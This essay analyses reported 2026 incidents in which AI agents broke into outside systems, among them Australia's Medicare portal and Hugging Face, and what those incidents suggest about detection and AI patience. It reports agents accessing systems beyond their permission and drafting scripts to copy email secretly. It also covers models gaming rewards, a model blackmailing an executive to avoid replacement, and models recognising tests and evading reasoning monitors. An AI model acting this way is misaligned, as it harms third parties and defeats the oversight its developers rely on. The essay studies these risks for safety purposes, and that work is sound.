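| January: an early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | Anthropic, August | September | Anthropic notified those affected; METR agreed to investigate |
| From April: three more Claude models did the same | Anthropic, July | 30 July | Anthropic paused some tests and training |
| May: Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | Unclear |
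| 18 June: an OpenAI agent read non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, 11 or 12 August | To the government on 10 September, to the public on 24 September | Australia took the portal offline and began inquiries |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI paused some training |
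| 20 September: an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access | OpenAI, apparently the same day | By 25 September | OpenAI paused training for 11 days |
| 20 October: agents run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI | Epoch AI, while it was happening | 16 November | Epoch AI blocked direct access |
| Autumn: an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly but never ran them | OpenAI, within weeks | 18 November | OpenAI published a report |

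Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began looking for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed its own. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases, the earliest from April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic later said this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the January case in August while gathering records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, so few such cases probably remain in its records.

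Google's case also came to light late. bzh.life's Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* says people considered it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's January break-in happened four months earlier.

The time between act and discovery shrank over the year, from about seven months for the January case to about eight weeks for the Medicare case, and then to days or less. Some of the improvement must be real, because companies began to monitor their agents more closely. But a list made in late 2026 can't include an October break-in that nobody discovers until May 2027.

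### 84 days in Australia

OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation, a task close to ordinary work. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read files that weren't public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

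The warning came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, on 11 August, and another 30 to tell the government, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

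Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes parliamentary documents showing that OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident as "low" impact and took the portal offline five days after the email. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it after nine days.

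On 16 September, OpenAI committed to regular disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Press reports quoted in the Australian documents say it will publish, within 12 business days, cases that need only a minor investigation. Had that limit applied from 12 August, the public would have heard about Medicare by 28 August, almost four weeks sooner. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI knew. The policy is voluntary, whereas American law requires companies to report driverless-car crashes. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

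### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but they didn't know who was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack's effects, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. It found trouble in its own systems on 19 July and realised the next day that the two incidents were one.

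OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's own technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents on the internet without permission around late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on call let the test continue. The break-in began two weeks later. If the response window opened in late May, OpenAI had about six weeks to act before the break-in and used almost none of that time.

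This strongly supports the step of unnoticed learning, since people saw the conduct but didn't take it as a warning. The agents may also have learned some of this conduct in approved training. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly looked for ways around the rules when their tools weren't working, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The company recognised the importance of this only after the harm.

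Anthropic caught one case of such learning in time in February, when it noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, went back to a version from three days earlier, and changed the training tasks. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. When it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

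To find out what faulty training tasks could do to a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as bad. An AI can therefore pick up a dangerous habit in work that its developer has approved. But the experiment tested willingness to do harm and didn't measure how easily an AI could learn a practical trade unnoticed.

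### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training, including some for its Astra model, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back the largest runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, less than six weeks after tracing the break-in to its agents. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August.

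During its second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. When OpenAI announced in October that training had resumed, the two groups had not verified all the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

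OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, less than half the time it took to discover the Medicare breach. Its delay in releasing a new model was also less than half that time. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

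The legal consequences have come more slowly and may last longer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That week it announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

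The length of the pauses matters for the delay argument because an AI that slips up can go on learning if its developer soon lets it resume work. An 11-day pause would add about 2% to the 18 months of practice the AI needed in the earlier invented example. The response might be much harsher if an AI physically injured someone, as it was when Cruise lost its permits.

### Were these agents capable of waiting?

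An optimist would point out that the agents did little to hide their actions. Anthropic found that its models never tried to conceal what they had done and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the Trajectory Labs agents sent Epoch AI's test system 36,411 requests in three hours. Their task was impossible, and the researchers had ordered them never to give up. If seriously flawed systems expose themselves this readily, few would behave perfectly through years of factory work.

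Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 20% chance each month of doing something it shouldn't. If people always notice, its chance of a clean record over 18 months is 0.8^18, or about 2%. If they notice only one such act in four, the monthly chance of exposure falls to 5% and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.95^18, or about 40%. The optimist's case therefore depends heavily on how many acts go unseen, which nobody knows.

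OpenAI's estimate of unauthorised activity by its models grew as it investigated. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used accounts on other services. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, though many of those incidents may have been minor. The company says its search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few factories keep records nearly as complete as an agent's transcript, so a similar search of robot work would probably find less.

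Counts by outsiders have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what people report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, the highest rate so far, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The rise could come from more incidents or from more reporting after the Hugging Face incident.

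These incidents may also be poor evidence about AI patience, because the agents were trying to finish a task within hours or days and had nothing to gain by waiting. The AI in *AI 2027* waits because its aims span decades. The incidents are good evidence that careless systems get noticed, but weak evidence about a system with long-term aims, if anyone ever builds one. They are not evidence against the possibility that an AI works honestly at first and acquires hostile aims only later.

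### Models that behave differently under test

Developers could test models for hostile aims, but a model may detect the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

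Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The comparison relies on what the model wrote, which may not match what drove its choice.

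In Anthropic's 2026 incidents the effect seems to have been the opposite, with models doing harm while writing that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The company at first took the models' statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that judgement as too strong. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying of the models, had ignored plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers reran the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more risk to real people but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

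The two results may be compatible. A model that suspects a test of its ethics has a reason to behave well, while one given a hacking exercise may consider it acceptable to attack a simulated target. Either way, a model's conduct in a test is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, and Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

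Unauthorized acts may be getting harder to notice. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts.

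A long record of real work avoids part of this difficulty, because an AI that runs a production line every day has little reason to think the line is a simulation. But the record covers only situations that come up on the job. A factory AI may go years without a chance to seize anything valuable, and its good behaviour in that time would not show what it would do if it had the chance.
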